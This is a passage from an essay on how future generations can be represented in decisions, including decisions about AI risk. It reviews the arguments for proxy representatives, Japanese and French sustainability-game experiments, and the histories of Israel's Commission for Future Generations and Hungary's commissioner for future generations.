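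Consent is hardest to arrange when a risk falls on everyone, which is why Häggström would have to ask a majority of humanity. It is much easier to arrange when the risk is that a company's agents might enter particular systems. Governments could require a developer to get permission before its agents probe a site for weaknesses, and to stop them when a site refuses access. Australia could also make prompt notice a condition of doing business there.

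Young workers need something else, since an employer who decides not to hire a graduate has usually done her no legal wrong. Redistribution could help her without proof of fault, for example if a government taxed some of the gains from AI to subsidise first jobs or training. *Why They Disagree* compares Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will be concentrated and whether the labour market will recover by itself, which evidence might settle. They also disagree about whether the government should help people who lose from a change that benefits people on average, a question that evidence can't answer.

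None of these remedies needs a proxy representative, a person or body appointed to speak for people who cannot speak for themselves. An accident victim can sue, a worker can campaign for a subsidy, and a government can refuse consent. Many of these people lack the money or power to make others listen. Better-funded courts, unions and regulators would change that, but an advocate for the unborn would not.

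The same remedies protect future generations only where their interests match those of the living. As in Bostrom's model, a regulator who counted only people alive today could license a launch of superintelligence even though a delay would benefit future generations. In the lock-in example, the majority who voted for the security charter would have no reason to sue anyone.

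## Speaking for people not yet born: arguments and experiments

Unborn people cannot sue or campaign, so someone alive today has to defend their interests. One proposal is to appoint a proxy representative for them, much as a court appoints a guardian to speak for a child.

### The case for a proxy

Many political theorists hold that a decision should take account of everyone it significantly affects. A security charter that nobody can repeal would affect people born a century later at least as much as the voters who approve it, so on this principle those people should have a say. But politicians answer to people who can vote, and elections give them no reason to let future generations have one.

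The principle that everyone affected should count is itself disputed. In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, Setälä (2024) argues that it is a principle of justice, whereas democracy means that a people governs itself. Applying the principle strictly would give people more or less influence according to what they stood to lose, which conflicts with political equality.

### Misjudgement and neglect

Setälä distinguishes two ways in which a democracy can fail future generations. One is misrepresentation, in which people get the interests of future generations wrong through ignorance, bias or deliberate distortion. The other is negligence, in which people don't care enough to take those interests properly into account. Nobody may raise the issue, officials may never study the long-term effects, or they may know the effects and still give in to a lobby or a majority of voters. Unborn people are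 easy to neglect because they have no names or faces, and statistics rarely move anyone.

In the earlier example, where a year's delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it is fairly clear that someone speaking for the unborn should ask for the delay. A company that understood this and released its model anyway would be neglecting them. The founders of the security charter, by contrast, may have believed they were benefiting their descendants, and a proxy appointed at the time might have agreed.

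A proxy is therefore better at correcting neglect of long-term effects than misjudgement about them. An official whose job is to raise these effects can make sure they come up and press ministries to study them. Stopping a government that knows the effects and doesn't care is harder, because the proxy needs some power, such as the right to delay a law, or has to change people's minds.

To reduce misjudgement, Setälä recommends expert forecasting and citizens' forums, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts and then debate in small moderated groups. But if a policy would require most members to give something up, they are unlikely to give much weight to claims made for the unborn, and they may reinforce one another's bias towards the present. Setälä suggests including several representatives of future generations and letting them confer separately before they join the rest.

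### Nobody can hire or fire the proxy

Setälä expects the representation of future generations to remain inadequate because they cannot choose or remove their representatives, as voters can with a member of parliament.

The philosophers Morten Byskov and Keith Hyams propose a substitute for consent in *Who Should Represent Future Generations in Climate Planning?* They argue that a legitimate representative must be willing and able to represent future generations in a way that we could reasonably expect those generations to approve of if they could. They call this the "hypothetical acceptance criterion" and compare it to medical consent, where a relative may decide for an unconscious patient but has to ask what the patient would have chosen.

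Almost any candidate could claim to pass this test, so Byskov and Hyams derive two more specific requirements from it. The representative should have experience similar to what future people will go through and be motivated to act for them. For climate planning, they conclude that the best candidates are people already suffering from floods, heat and drought. Such people know things that a scientific report leaves out. Psychological research also suggests that shared experience produces empathy, and that empathy makes people more willing to help. Another reason to choose people for their experience is that it is harder to fake than concern.

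The medical comparison is weaker than it looks because a relative has usually known the patient for years, and the patient may wake up and object. Byskov and Hyams also quote an objection from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that if a solution is fair, the claim that someone would have agreed to it adds nothing to the case for it. They take no side, but say that readers who agree with Dworkin can take their test to mean that the proxy must consider future people's interests fairly. On that reading, though, the test only describes a good proxy and no longer replaces consent.

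Choosing proxies who share future people's experience is also harder for AI than for climate change. Byskov and Hyams limit their argument to climate planning, and their reasoning favours different representatives for different issues. People who have lived under a dictatorship have some idea of what it would be like to be born into a locked-in regime. But nobody has lived alongside superintelligence, and extinction would leave no later people whose experience a proxy could share. A proxy who argues against extinction on behalf of the unborn has to rely on the impersonal view that it matters whether those lives ever begin.

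### Unknown wishes and private agendas

Future people will disagree with one another as much as we do, and nobody knows what they will want. Setälä points out that politicians can invoke future generations to justify almost anything, from keeping the environment livable to preserving particular cultural values or even restoring an empire.

Almost everyone will want a livable environment, so a proxy who sticks to such basic needs is unlikely to misrepresent later people. When their wishes are uncertain, the proxy can ask that they be free to choose for themselves. In the charter example, the proxy would argue for the renewable version, without having to guess what the third generation will think of it. But later people may want some things to be permanent, such as a ban on engineered plagues.

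The proxy may also use the office to promote a private cause, and no constituent can object that she never asked for it. Setälä thinks public debate can expose the crudest distortions but can't fully replace objections from constituents.

Even an honest proxy could be partial. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* describes two experiments with about 3,200 people in total. Participants made more sustainable choices when they believed the future beneficiaries would belong to their own group, and more selfish ones when they believed outsiders would benefit. The groups in one experiment were Japan and China. A proxy appointed by a single government might likewise care mainly about that country's descendants, and might even conclude that they would be best off if their country won the AI race.

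Byskov and Hyams consider a related worry about their own candidates, who are suffering now and may want quick relief funded by debt that later generations must repay. They reply that many measures, such as reducing inequality, help both groups, and that empathy would restrain the representatives. The first reply works only when present and future interests agree, which is when future generations least need a representative. The second is more relevant, but it relies on studies of how people help others who are already alive.

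### Taking power from present voters

Any influence a proxy for future generations has reduces the influence of today's voters. Byskov and Hyams respond by separating the choice of the representative from the power of the office. In their view, the proxy may argue solely for future generations, as a lawyer does for her client, as long as the surrounding institution balances those claims against the interests of living people.

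Setälä adds that constitutions, courts and expert bodies already restrict elected politicians, and that a citizens' forum would at least involve more of the public than those do. She describes a proposal by the political theorist Michael MacKenzie for a second chamber of randomly selected citizens, who would review every bill for its long-term effects and could delay it.

These replies are convincing for a proxy who can speak, demand information or delay a decision, but much less so for one who can cast deciding votes. If votes were proportional to the number of people represented, a proxy for the trillion future people in the earlier calculations would have 125 votes for every living person's one, and would win every time. Any smaller share would be a compromise living people had negotiated among themselves. Some scholars do think future generations should have the larger say on climate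 policy, because they will suffer most of the damage.

### A game about leaving something for the next group

The Japanese economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo proposed choosing some living people to act as an "imaginary future generation" and negotiate with everyone else. He had casually called the idea a "Ministry of the Future". Saijo (2019) recalls in *Future Design* that he was then astonished to learn from a colleague that the Iroquois, a Native American people, decide such matters from the viewpoint of the seventh generation to come.

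Saijo and three colleagues tested the idea in 2014 with 180 students at Kochi University of Technology and published the results in 2017. The students played in groups of three, and each group had up to ten minutes to choose between two options and divide the money. The first group in a chain could take 3,600 or 2,700 yen. If a group took the larger amount, both options shrank by 900 yen for the next group. If it took the smaller amount, the next group had the same options. Five groups that all take the larger amount get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and 0 yen, or 9,000 in total. If they all take the smaller amount, they get 13,500 in total.

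In some chains, the researchers told one member of each group to negotiate on behalf of the later groups. That member's pay still depended on what the present group received. The sustainable option was chosen by 21 of 35 groups (60 percent) with such a member, compared with 7 of 25 groups (28 percent) without one.

The proxies also influenced the other members. At the end of the discussion, 54 percent of the ordinary members in groups with a proxy favoured the sustainable option, compared with 28 percent of members in groups without one. Discussions in groups with a proxy lasted nearly six minutes on average, compared with three and a half minutes in the other groups. But 10 of the 33 proxies whose final position the researchers could classify favoured taking the larger amount.

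The students also answered questions that measured how much they cared about other people's outcomes. In groups where all three members were generous by this measure, about half chose the sustainable option whether or not they had a proxy. The proxy made a difference in the less generous groups, which suggests that proxies mainly counteract neglect.

The result is less certain than it would be with 60 independent groups, because there were only twelve chains and each group could see on a whiteboard what earlier groups in its chain had chosen. The researchers also warned that Japanese students might have felt pressure to do what their professors seemed to want.

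### Giving people extra votes

If having someone speak for later groups helps, giving that person an extra vote might help too. Katsuki and Hizen (2020), in *Does Voting Solve the Intergenerational Sustainability Dilemma?*, had 144 students play the same game with secret ballots instead of discussion. With one vote each, groups chose the sustainable option about 9 percent of the time. This rose to 15 percent when one of the three members had a second vote to cast for the later groups, and to 17 percent when all three did. Participants cast only about half of these proxy votes for the sustainable option.

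Proxies for future generations may have more influence by speaking than by voting, because speaking, unlike a secret ballot, can change other people's minds. The two studies differ in other ways, though, so comparing them doesn't prove this.

Extra votes can also change how other people vote. In the experiment in *Voting on Behalf of a Future Generation* (2019), two voters chose between an equal split, which gave 500 yen each to themselves and a third person representing the future, and a split that gave the voters 600 each and the third person 300. When one voter received a second vote without explanation, the share of single-vote voters choosing the equal split fell from 35 to 30 percent. If the extra vote had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 6 percent of the time, so the single-vote voters probably became slightly more selfish. When the researchers explained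 that the second vote was for the future generation, the single-vote voters' choices barely changed, and about 70 percent of the second votes went to the equal split.

Students rarely have children, so another team ran a similar experiment with 54 visitors to a university festival and gave the extra votes to parents first. The results, reported in *Proxy Voting for Future Generations* (2023), were no better. The most selfish option's share of the vote fell from 53 to 48 percent, which was not statistically significant, and it received 5 of the 18 proxy votes. Older participants were more likely than younger ones to favour the future, and parents were less likely to than childless people of the same age. The sample is tiny, but these results are a reason not to assume that young people or parents make the best proxies. The paper also describes an online experiment with 2,000 parents in which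 extra votes on behalf of children led to smaller donations to groups working for a better future.

### Conflict among the living

Ordinary voting can sometimes protect later generations without a proxy. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser and colleagues, 2014) describes a game in which each generation of five people draws on a common pool, which refills for the next generation unless the five take too much. When the players voted on how much each could take, and the median vote was binding, all 20 pools survived. Katsuki and Hizen explain that most players in that game already wanted to hold back, and the vote let them restrain a greedy minority. In the Kochi game most people preferred the larger amount, so voting carried out that preference.

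A French experiment separated conflict between generations from conflict within a generation. Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) had visitors at public science events play a similar game, reported in *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*. When one person decided for a whole generation, 97.8 percent of those in the first generation took no more than the pool could replace. When three people decided separately, without talking, only 69.9 percent kept to their share. At that rate, three randomly chosen players would all keep to their share only about a third of the time, although some players took so little that they made up for others.

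Bayle and colleagues conclude that many people care about the future but take more for themselves because they expect others to take too much. This explanation is plausible but untested, since they did not ask participants what they expected others to do. If it is right, it applies closely to the race between AI companies, where each may think its own caution is pointless because its rivals will go ahead. A proxy for the unborn would do little about that, but a rule that bound every company might help.

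### Later tests and town trials

Researchers have since asked people to imagine the future themselves, without a separate proxy. In an experiment in *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021), people playing alone took the viewpoint of the next generation before making their own choice. This made them 15.8 percent more likely to choose the sustainable option, according to the research review in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

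Kuo and colleagues tested a similar exercise on a real policy question in an online survey in Taiwan. Half the respondents answered five open questions about the lives of future generations and then took the role of a future person. This made them 11 percent more likely to choose a carbon tax over a scheme without one, though none of them had to pay the tax.

The method has not always worked. Kuo and colleagues cite a study in Bangladesh in which using an imaginary future generation had a significant effect in rural areas but little in cities, and another study in which it did not make people more willing to donate to environmental organisations.

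Japanese towns, beginning with the township of Yahaba, have asked participants in their planning to represent future generations. Setälä describes an exercise in which half the participants played future generations, wearing special clothes. It changed participants' policy priorities and made conflicts between present and future interests explicit. In the water planning that Kuo and colleagues review, groups that imagined themselves in the future produced markedly different visions for 2050. A large survey also found that taking this viewpoint made people more willing to accept higher water rates. These results are closer to real politics than a game played for a few thousand yen, but they mostly concern what people proposed or said they would accept. Living residents also benefit from sound water pipes, so the trials don't isolate concern for the unborn.

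Saijo gives an example of how neglect can hurt the living too. He writes that a huge earthquake will hit Kochi, where he lives, within the next few decades, but that nobody is preparing the city's infrastructure for it.

### The distance from a laboratory to a government

In the Kochi game, a group that chose the sustainable option gave up 900 yen, or about three dollars a person. Delaying a powerful AI model by a year could cost a company billions of dollars and lead to the deaths of some patients. A proxy who can persuade two students to give up three dollars each may not persuade a government to accept losses on that scale.

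The players also knew exactly how much the next group would lose from each choice, and the instructions told the proxy whom to speak for. The game therefore tests whether a proxy can overcome neglect, but it provides almost no evidence about misjudgement. With AI, people disagree about how much a delay would reduce the risk, and a proxy would have to take a position on that before arguing for anything. The later groups also already existed. Participants could see them in the waiting room, and no choice could prevent them from being born.

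The experiments may understate what a proxy could do. To avoid steering participants, the researchers referred to later "groups" and never mentioned future generations. A real proxy could explain who would suffer and how, and would have months to make the case instead of ten minutes.

But the researchers assigned the proxy's role by lot, so nobody sought it to gain influence. Nobody outside the room lost money when a group chose the sustainable option, and the other two members could not dismiss the proxy or abolish the role. Outside the experiment, a company facing a costly delay could lobby the government to dismiss a representative of future generations and abolish the office.

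## Israel's Commission for Future Generations, 2001 to 2006

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created an office to represent future generations in 2001, left it empty after 2006 and abolished it in 2010. Its only head was Shlomo Shoham, a retired judge. Much of the evidence about the office's influence comes from him, so that evidence deserves more caution than the text of the law or the minutes of the debates.

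### Lapid's bill

The idea for the Commission came from Joseph (Tommy) Lapid, leader of the liberal party Shinui, who had been in parliament for about a year and a half. Shoham and Nira Lamay, who was a lawyer at the Commission, write in the *Handbook of Intergenerational Justice* (2006) that no public campaign preceded it. In his notes to the bill, Lapid argued that politicians solve the problems that worry today's voters and hope that the rest will fall to another government. He gave the example of the millennium bug, a date fault in old software that he thought someone looking ahead would have prevented.

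The Knesset's Constitution, Law and Justice Committee considered the bill on 31 July 2000, and its minutes (2000) list only two members as present, the chair and Lapid himself. Shoham attended as the committee's legal adviser. The first reading followed in November, and the Knesset passed the law on 19 March 2001. By then the bill was much weaker, because the governing coalition would accept only an advisory body inside parliament. The table draws on Shoham and Lamay's comparison.

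| | Lapid's bill | The law |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Independent public corporation | Unit of the Knesset |
| Task | Represent future generations in parliament and government | Give opinions and advice to the Knesset |
| Choice of commissioner | Secret ballot of all members | Speaker, from candidates a committee recommends |
| Duty on ministers | Consult the commissioner before issuing some regulations | None |
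| Future generations | People not yet born who will one day belong to the population | No definition |

The committee that recommended candidates had three Knesset members and three academics. Candidates had to have been out of politics for two years, and the Speaker could renew the five-year term. Shoham and Lamay think it helped that Shoham had already worked in parliament, because members saw the office as part of their own institution.

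### What the law allowed

*Knesset Law (Amendment No. 14)* (2001) lists twelve subjects: science, technology, development, the environment, natural resources, building and planning, quality of life, health, education, demography, the economy and law. The Constitution Committee could add more. Defence and foreign affairs are not listed. The law does not expressly forbid them, but Shoham and Lamay treat them as excluded. They saw an advantage in this, because Israeli politics revolves around defence and staying out of it helped the Commission look neutral.

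The commissioner could demand any document he needed for his work from ministries, local authorities, state companies and other bodies that the State Comptroller, Israel's public auditor, inspects. He had no such power over ordinary private companies. A minister could refuse to release a document if doing so might endanger national security, foreign relations or public safety, but still had to hand over any part that posed no such risk.

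Shoham used this power to get pollution readings for Israel's water sources and the minutes of a committee that approved genetic experiments on people. He also sought information about a government-owned electrochemical plant that had closed in 2004 after contaminating its surroundings. Many of its workers had been ill for years. He asked for their medical files, the plant's safety rules and decades of inspection reports, then took what he found to the press. Shoham and Lamay report that a public campaign and, eventually, legal attention followed.

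The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill. If he found that one particularly affected future generations, he told the Speaker, and the committee handling it had to invite him to its discussions. The full Knesset then received a summary of his opinion with the bill before voting.

The commissioner could not introduce bills himself. The Knesset Commission for Future Generations listed initiating bills among its powers in a paper describing its work, but the law allowed it only to make recommendations and advise Knesset members. In practice, the Commission drafted proposals and found members willing to submit them.

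The Commission's best-known power was its right to time to prepare for committee discussions. Committee chairs had to agree the date of a discussion with the commissioner and give him reasonable time to collect data and prepare an opinion. The Commission's English translation adds "at his discretion" without making clear whose discretion it means. The Hebrew text gives the discretion to the committee chair, so Shoham could ask for a postponement but could not order one. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations*, a short online profile, cites the World Future Council's view that the Commission had an informal veto over law-making. That overstates its legal position, since the Knesset could hear Shoham's opinion and still pass the bill.

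A request for time could still be a serious threat when the government faced a deadline. If the Knesset fails to pass a state budget by the end of March, it must dissolve and hold elections, which neither the coalition nor the opposition usually wants. Waiting a few weeks for an expert opinion could therefore trigger an election and put every member's seat at risk.

### Bills the Commission tried to change

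The clearest example came before the vote on the 2003 budget. To stay within its spending plans, the government wanted to postpone for several years a law that would integrate children with special needs into ordinary schools. Shoham argued in committee that the delay would save less than 1 percent of the budget and that society would pay much more later, when thousands of these children became adults who depended on its support. He also told officials that, if necessary, he would ask the chair for time to write a fuller opinion. With the budget vote only days away, the government gave in, and the Knesset enacted the law.

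Shoham and Lamay are the only source for this account, and they had an interest in showing that the office worked. The order of events fits their explanation, but Shoham had made his argument openly before he made the threat, and the children had parents who could vote. It is therefore hard to know whether the argument, the threat or the parents' votes persuaded the government.

In March 2002 Tamar Gozansky, who chaired the committee on children's rights, asked Shoham to support another bill, which would require every new bill to state its effect on children. He backed it in committee and before the full Knesset. After it passed, he oversaw its application, which meant changing the Knesset's rules of procedure. The Commission justified its involvement by saying that future generations begin with "the next baby to be born tomorrow morning", but in practice it also included children already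 alive. Both laws therefore mainly helped living people, although unborn children would also benefit if the laws lasted.

The Commission's most ambitious proposal for future generations was a bill to make sustainable development a constitutional right, which it drafted after the UN's 2002 summit in Johannesburg. Israel has no formal constitution, but it has Basic Laws, which are harder to amend than ordinary laws, and the rights in them take precedence when rights conflict. Two Knesset members submitted the bill, but the coalition insisted on reducing it to an ordinary law. When Shoham and Lamay wrote their chapter, the bill's supporters had resubmitted it and were still negotiating with the government. The Commission's right to ask for time did not help, because the government was in no hurry to pass the bill.

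Much of the Commission's other work concerned who would make later decisions. The coastal protection law of 2004 left many questions to a committee of officials and professionals. The Commission warned that nearly every ministry would want to relax the limits on building, and that local authorities profit from the coast. It asked for a committee balanced among planners, marine biologists, environmental groups and members of the public. Trying to shape the committee's membership was sensible for an office that at first could afford no more than four professionals and could not follow every building permit.

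In 2010 Shoham told the Knesset that the Commission had dealt with 273 matters in five years, including 93 bills, and submitted 145 position papers and opinions. These figures do not measure how many bills would have turned out differently without the Commission.

### An empty post, then repeal

Shoham took office as the Knesset was raising its own budget and cutting welfare, and the press called the new Commission a luxury. Knesset members soon proposed two bills, one to reduce its powers and one to abolish it. Shoham and Lamay say press coverage later helped rescue it, because members began to respect an office that attracted public interest.

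When Shoham's term ended in 2006, nobody replaced him. The law called for a new appointment at least thirty days before a term ended, but only "as far as possible". It also provided for a member of the Commission's staff to fill in while the post was vacant. Instead, some of the staff moved to other jobs in the Knesset and others lost theirs, according to Akerman and Garma's *The Commission for Future Generations*, a position paper from Reichman University.

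The Knesset House Committee's minutes of 30 October 2006 list Shoham as the former commissioner. The agenda included a request from Avigdor Yitzhaki, the coalition chairman, to speed up his bill to abolish the post. The law establishing the post stayed in force for four more years, but nobody held the job.

In 2010 Yariv Levin, who chaired the House Committee, and Moshe Gafni, an ultra-Orthodox member, proposed a bill with one operative line, which would repeal the whole chapter on the commissioner. The committee voted four to one on 23 November to send it to its first reading. Akerman and Garma date the final repeal to December 2010. Accounts that give 2006 as the end refer to the closing of the office.

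### What members objected to

The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017) cites a 2013 paper by the Knesset's research centre, which gives two reasons for abolishing the Commission: its expense, and members' feeling that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. It also quotes a member who complained that the Commission had not separated providing facts from "determining morally what is good and what is bad", and that an outsider was depriving members of their role.

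The Knesset House Committee's minutes (2010) show what members meant by this. Gafni said members already had to answer to legal advisers, the State Comptroller and the Supreme Court, and that one more overseer would weaken elected representatives further. Rachel Adatto thought the office had suited 2001 but was now unnecessary, because the environment ministry was strong and many members cared about the subject. Avraham Michaeli objected to paying for two bodies when the Knesset's research centre could do the job.

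Levin accepted that members needed information about long-term effects, but he objected to a commissioner saying what the Knesset should do. He said he could argue with another member as an equal, but not with "the oracle of Delphi". Voters had elected him to promote certain views, whereas a commissioner would present his own views with the authority of a neutral expert. Levin also feared that the next commissioner might be a judge who wanted to extend the courts' power into parliament.

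Levin's objection is the problem of the unaccountable proxy that Setälä describes. It is strongest on questions of value, such as how much growth to give up for open land. But members' opinions are no more neutral than a commissioner's, and members remained free to reject his. Dov Khenin replied that the office could neither bind nor supervise the Knesset. He argued that it existed because elections reward short-term thinking, which the research centre could not correct because it supplied data without recommendations. Nitzan Horowitz added that the centre waited for members to ask, whereas the commissioner could raise a matter nobody had noticed.

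Both men offered to reform the office. Horowitz suggested letting each new Knesset replace the commissioner and stating explicitly that the office would keep out of foreign and security policy. Shoham said he would accept losing the delay clause. He told the committee that nobody had used his opinions against the Knesset in court, and that the next commissioner should be a professor of ecology rather than a judge. Levin went ahead with the repeal unchanged.

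Shoham traced the campaign against the Commission to 2006, when the prime minister, the government and the Speaker all changed. He said it grew out of cases in which the Commission had supported a long-term policy and people with particular interests had lost out. Levin replied that this was exactly his complaint, because Shoham was treating his own view as objective and everyone else's as self-interest. Horowitz also hinted at personal motives behind the earlier attempts at abolition. The committee did not examine either suggestion.

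### Whether delay made the office and then destroyed it

The power to delay seems to explain some of the Commission's influence, but not most of it. Shoham rarely invoked it, and then only behind the scenes. A threat can work without being carried out, but this one could work only on a government in a hurry, and the school integration law is the only case that Shoham and Lamay describe in detail. His other results came from information that officials had not published, access to the press, and members who were willing to adopt his proposals.

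The evidence that delay led to the Commission's abolition is weaker. Shoham warned that using the power to delay would antagonise both coalition and opposition, and that power was probably part of what members meant by too much authority. But the first bills against the Commission came when it had barely begun work. By 2010 it had not delayed anything for four years, and Shoham's offer to give up the power changed nothing. Levin's objection would apply equally to a commissioner who could only publish opinions. Delay may have mattered more to the people who left the post empty in 2006.

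The way the office ended points to a more basic weakness, its dependence on the legislators whose short-term thinking it was supposed to correct. The Speaker appointed the commissioner, the Knesset funded him, and its members could end the office by doing nothing. Lapid's independent corporation would have been harder to deprive of funding, but a majority could still have repealed it or failed to elect anyone.

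Some Israelis have tried to bring the Commission back. Five Knesset members proposed the *Future Generations Commission Bill* (2021), which restored Lapid's definition of future generations as people not yet born. Akerman and Garma propose putting a new commission under the prime minister instead of the Knesset and letting it hold ministries to its plans. It would have authority over the government that Shoham never had, but its survival would depend on a single politician.

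## Hungary's commissioner for future generations, from 2008

Hungary's parliament created an office for future generations in late 2007, more than a year after Israel's became vacant. The Hungarian commissioner could investigate complaints from the public and go to court, but his office remained independent for less than four years.

### From a campaign to a law

An ombudsman is an official, independent of the government, who investigates complaints against public authorities. Hungary elected its first ombudsmen in 1995, and in 2000 a campaign group called Protect the Future proposed one for future generations. László Sólyom, a former president of the Constitutional Court, drafted the group's bill. He compared the new official to a legal guardian (Debisso and Szabó, 2021, *An Institution for a Sustainable Future*).

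Two members of parliament introduced the bill in 2001, but it needed a two-thirds majority and the main opposition party didn't support it. Meanwhile, Protect the Future ran a shadow ombudsman, which followed the rules in the draft bill, took up environmental cases and published annual reports. In 2006, two committees approved the proposal, but the parliamentary term ended before a final vote.

Éva Tóth Ambrusné, a legal adviser at the office, describes how the campaigners then won over all five parties (*The Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations of Hungary and his Impact*, 2010). The Free Democrats wanted cheap government, so the campaigners proposed abolishing the post of deputy civil rights commissioner to make room for the new one. The main opposition party liked the idea of an official with strong powers to investigate the state. All the parties wanted to show that they could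 still cooperate after a scandal over a leaked speech in which the prime minister talked about withholding budget information before the election. As soon as the parties agreed at a round table, Protect the Future called a press conference, which made it hard for any of them to back out.

Parliament passed the law almost unanimously, with about 85 percent of the powers the group had asked for, but its subject had become narrower. According to Baranyai (2008), *Novel institutions relating to sustainable development in Hungary*, slides by another member of the office's staff for an OECD meeting, the original plan had covered social rights, children's rights and the conduct of companies, but Parliament adopted "a specific environmental ombudsman" whose powers mainly concerned state bodies. Tóth Ambrusné agrees that the law protected the environment of people alive now, though she thinks this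 inevitably helps later generations too.

The president of the republic nominated the commissioner, and two-thirds of parliament had to approve. Sólyom had become president in 2005, and the parties rejected his first three nominees, complaining that he had not consulted them. On 26 May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer. His term was six years, two years longer than parliament's, and only a two-thirds majority could remove him.

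### What the commissioner could do

Anyone could complain to Fülöp, and he could open an investigation himself. He could not take up a decision more than a year old or a case already before a court, and complainants usually had to try the ordinary appeals first. His staff could enter any premises and read any document without a court order. They sent their draft findings to everyone involved for comment. The authorities, companies and individuals he investigated had to answer his final recommendations by a deadline, but they did not have to follow them.

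Ministries had to consult the commissioner on any bill that affected the environment, but they sometimes sent him bills too late for him to comment properly, or not at all. He could speak in parliament and ask the Constitutional Court to review a law. The law also entitled him to help prepare Hungary's positions in the European Union, but by 2010 the government had not given him the documents he needed.

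His strongest powers concerned irreparable harm. If an official decision appeared illegal and might do irreversible damage to the environment, he could seek its suspension. He could also call on any person or company to stop a harmful activity and, if the reply was unsatisfactory, ask a court to suspend it. Gyula Bándi, who later held the post, writes in *The Hungarian Ombudsman for Future Generations* that the first office could even veto decisions of the public administration, but "veto" probably overstates the power. When Fülöp asked the state property council to suspend a reorganisation of regional water companies, his authority to intervene came into dispute. In a 2010 interview, he told Johnson and Asquith that his office lacked the powers of the executive branch.

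The office had a staff of 35, including 19 lawyers, two economists, two biologists, an engineer, a doctor and a climate expert. Parliament gave it 266.8 million forints in 2009, or a little under a million euros. By the end of that year it had received 422 complaints, opened 271 investigations and finished 97 of them. It published findings in 37 cases and found that someone had acted improperly in 26. Tóth Ambrusné blames the backlog on the work of setting up a new office.

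Most of the complaints were about local matters, especially building plans and noise. In one Budapest district, the council wanted to allow denser housing beside a motorway where noise and air pollution already exceeded the legal limits. After Fülöp objected, the council ordered an environmental assessment instead of passing the plan.

Fülöp sometimes influenced officials who disagreed with him. During a smog alert in January 2009, the mayor of Budapest banned some traffic and then announced that nobody could punish drivers who ignored the ban. Fülöp published a list of the penalties he thought the law already allowed. The mayor rejected this reading but asked for a clearer law, and when smog threatened again in 2010 he asked Fülöp's office for legal advice beforehand.

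### A radar station above Pécs

The Ministry of Defence planned a military radar on Tubes, a hill above the southern city of Pécs. The site was inside the zone that protects the drinking water of the city's 160,000 inhabitants. Baranyai's slides call the installation a NATO radar and list a complaint about it among those in progress in October 2008. Fülöp's office investigated and concluded that the project broke the zone's requirements in many respects.

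The Budapest Metropolitan Court ruled for the ministry, holding that a special law for military construction overrode the rules protecting water. The Supreme Court then cancelled the building permit. The ministry could have applied for another, but the defence minister announced that the radar would not be built on Tubes.

Fülöp's part in the victory is unclear. His first annual report, *Comprehensive Summary of the Report of the Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations* (2010), credits his office with taking the case to the Supreme Court. But he told Johnson and Asquith that the city and a campaign group had sued the ministry, and that his office had supported them at their request with four long letters of argument. Both accounts could be true. Either way, he had a city government and several years of local protest on his side, so the plaintiffs might have won without him.

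The case shows that a commissioner can challenge a military project, because the law defined his task by what was at risk, not by which ministry was responsible. Fülöp also worried that nobody knew the long-term effects of the radar's radiation on the human body. But the annual report describes the objection as one about drinking water, which was covered by rules that a court could apply.

### A straw-fired power plant near Tokaj

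Fülöp lost in court over a power plant at Szerencs, close to the Tokaj vineyards, a UNESCO World Heritage Site. The plant was to produce 50 megawatts by burning straw, while a typical straw-burning plant produces 3 or 4 and serves one or two villages. According to Fülöp, the operator would have had to fetch fuel from up to 80 kilometres away, with large trucks making 200 round trips a day, or one every seven minutes, day and night. The operator also considered growing grass for fuel, which would have changed the landscape.

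The authorities issued all the permits despite protests from the Tokaj villages. After several complaints, Fülöp's office found that the town had not carried out the required environmental assessment, that the inspectors had not checked how efficiently the plant would use its fuel, and that nobody had examined its effects on the World Heritage site. He recommended reversing the decision. The supervising authority refused, and when he sued, the court sided with the authority.

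By late 2010 the case had reached the Supreme Court, and Fülöp thought the investor's backers had already abandoned the project because of the local conflict. If so, the delay and publicity did more to stop it than the legal argument. The culture ministry also accepted his recommendation to draft a law on World Heritage sites, which governments had failed to do for more than twenty years, and invited his staff to help write it.

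Future generations had interests on both sides of this dispute. A plant that burns straw can replace one that burns coal or gas, and people born later will benefit from the lower emissions, but they also have an interest in preserving the vineyards they will inherit. Fülöp called it a tragic conflict when an environmental investment damages the environment. He chose to protect the vineyards, as the people living nearby also wanted.

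### Living complainants and unborn clients

In an interview with Lotherington (2016), *Interview with new trustee Dr. Sándor Fülöp*, Fülöp described his general approach as "more pragmatic than philosophical". He believed that local communities understand their own environmental problems best, and that open discussion within them filters out selfish and short-sighted interests. He also thought we have a stronger responsibility for the near future than for the distant future, because later generations will share the responsibility for what comes after them.

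This is reasonable for noise and smog, where what helps residents usually helps their descendants. But communities can be short-sighted too. The elected council of Páty, near Budapest, approved a golf course, a hotel and at least 1,400 homes on land that was supposed to separate towns. It rejected Fülöp's objections, and he prepared to go to the Constitutional Court.

A dispute over hot underground water came closer to a real intergenerational conflict. Hungarian users of this water for energy had to pump it back into the ground. Parliament considered a bill that would let the authorities exempt them, which would save present users money but might leave less water for later ones. Fülöp opposed the bill, the environment committee backed him unanimously, and President Sólyom vetoed it, but Parliament passed it anyway. Fülöp also failed to change the 2010 budget, despite publishing an analysis,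 writing to the prime minister and holding a conference.

He was most successful with legislation when members of parliament took up his arguments. When the government did not send him its forestry bill, for example, he raised his concerns with the environment committee, and its members proposed amendments based on them. Shoham had worked in much the same way in Israel.

### From commissioner to deputy

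A new constitution, the Fundamental Law, came into force on 1 January 2012 and merged the separate ombudsmen into one office under a Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The commissioner for future generations became one of that commissioner's two deputies. The table compares the old post with the new one. It uses Tóth Ambrusné's description of the old post and, for the new one, mainly the text of the 2011 Act that Bándi reproduces.

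| | 2008 to 2011 | Since 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Independent commissioner with his own office | Deputy in a shared office |
| Who proposes the candidate | President of the republic | The Commissioner for Fundamental Rights |
| Election | Two-thirds of parliament, for six years | The same |
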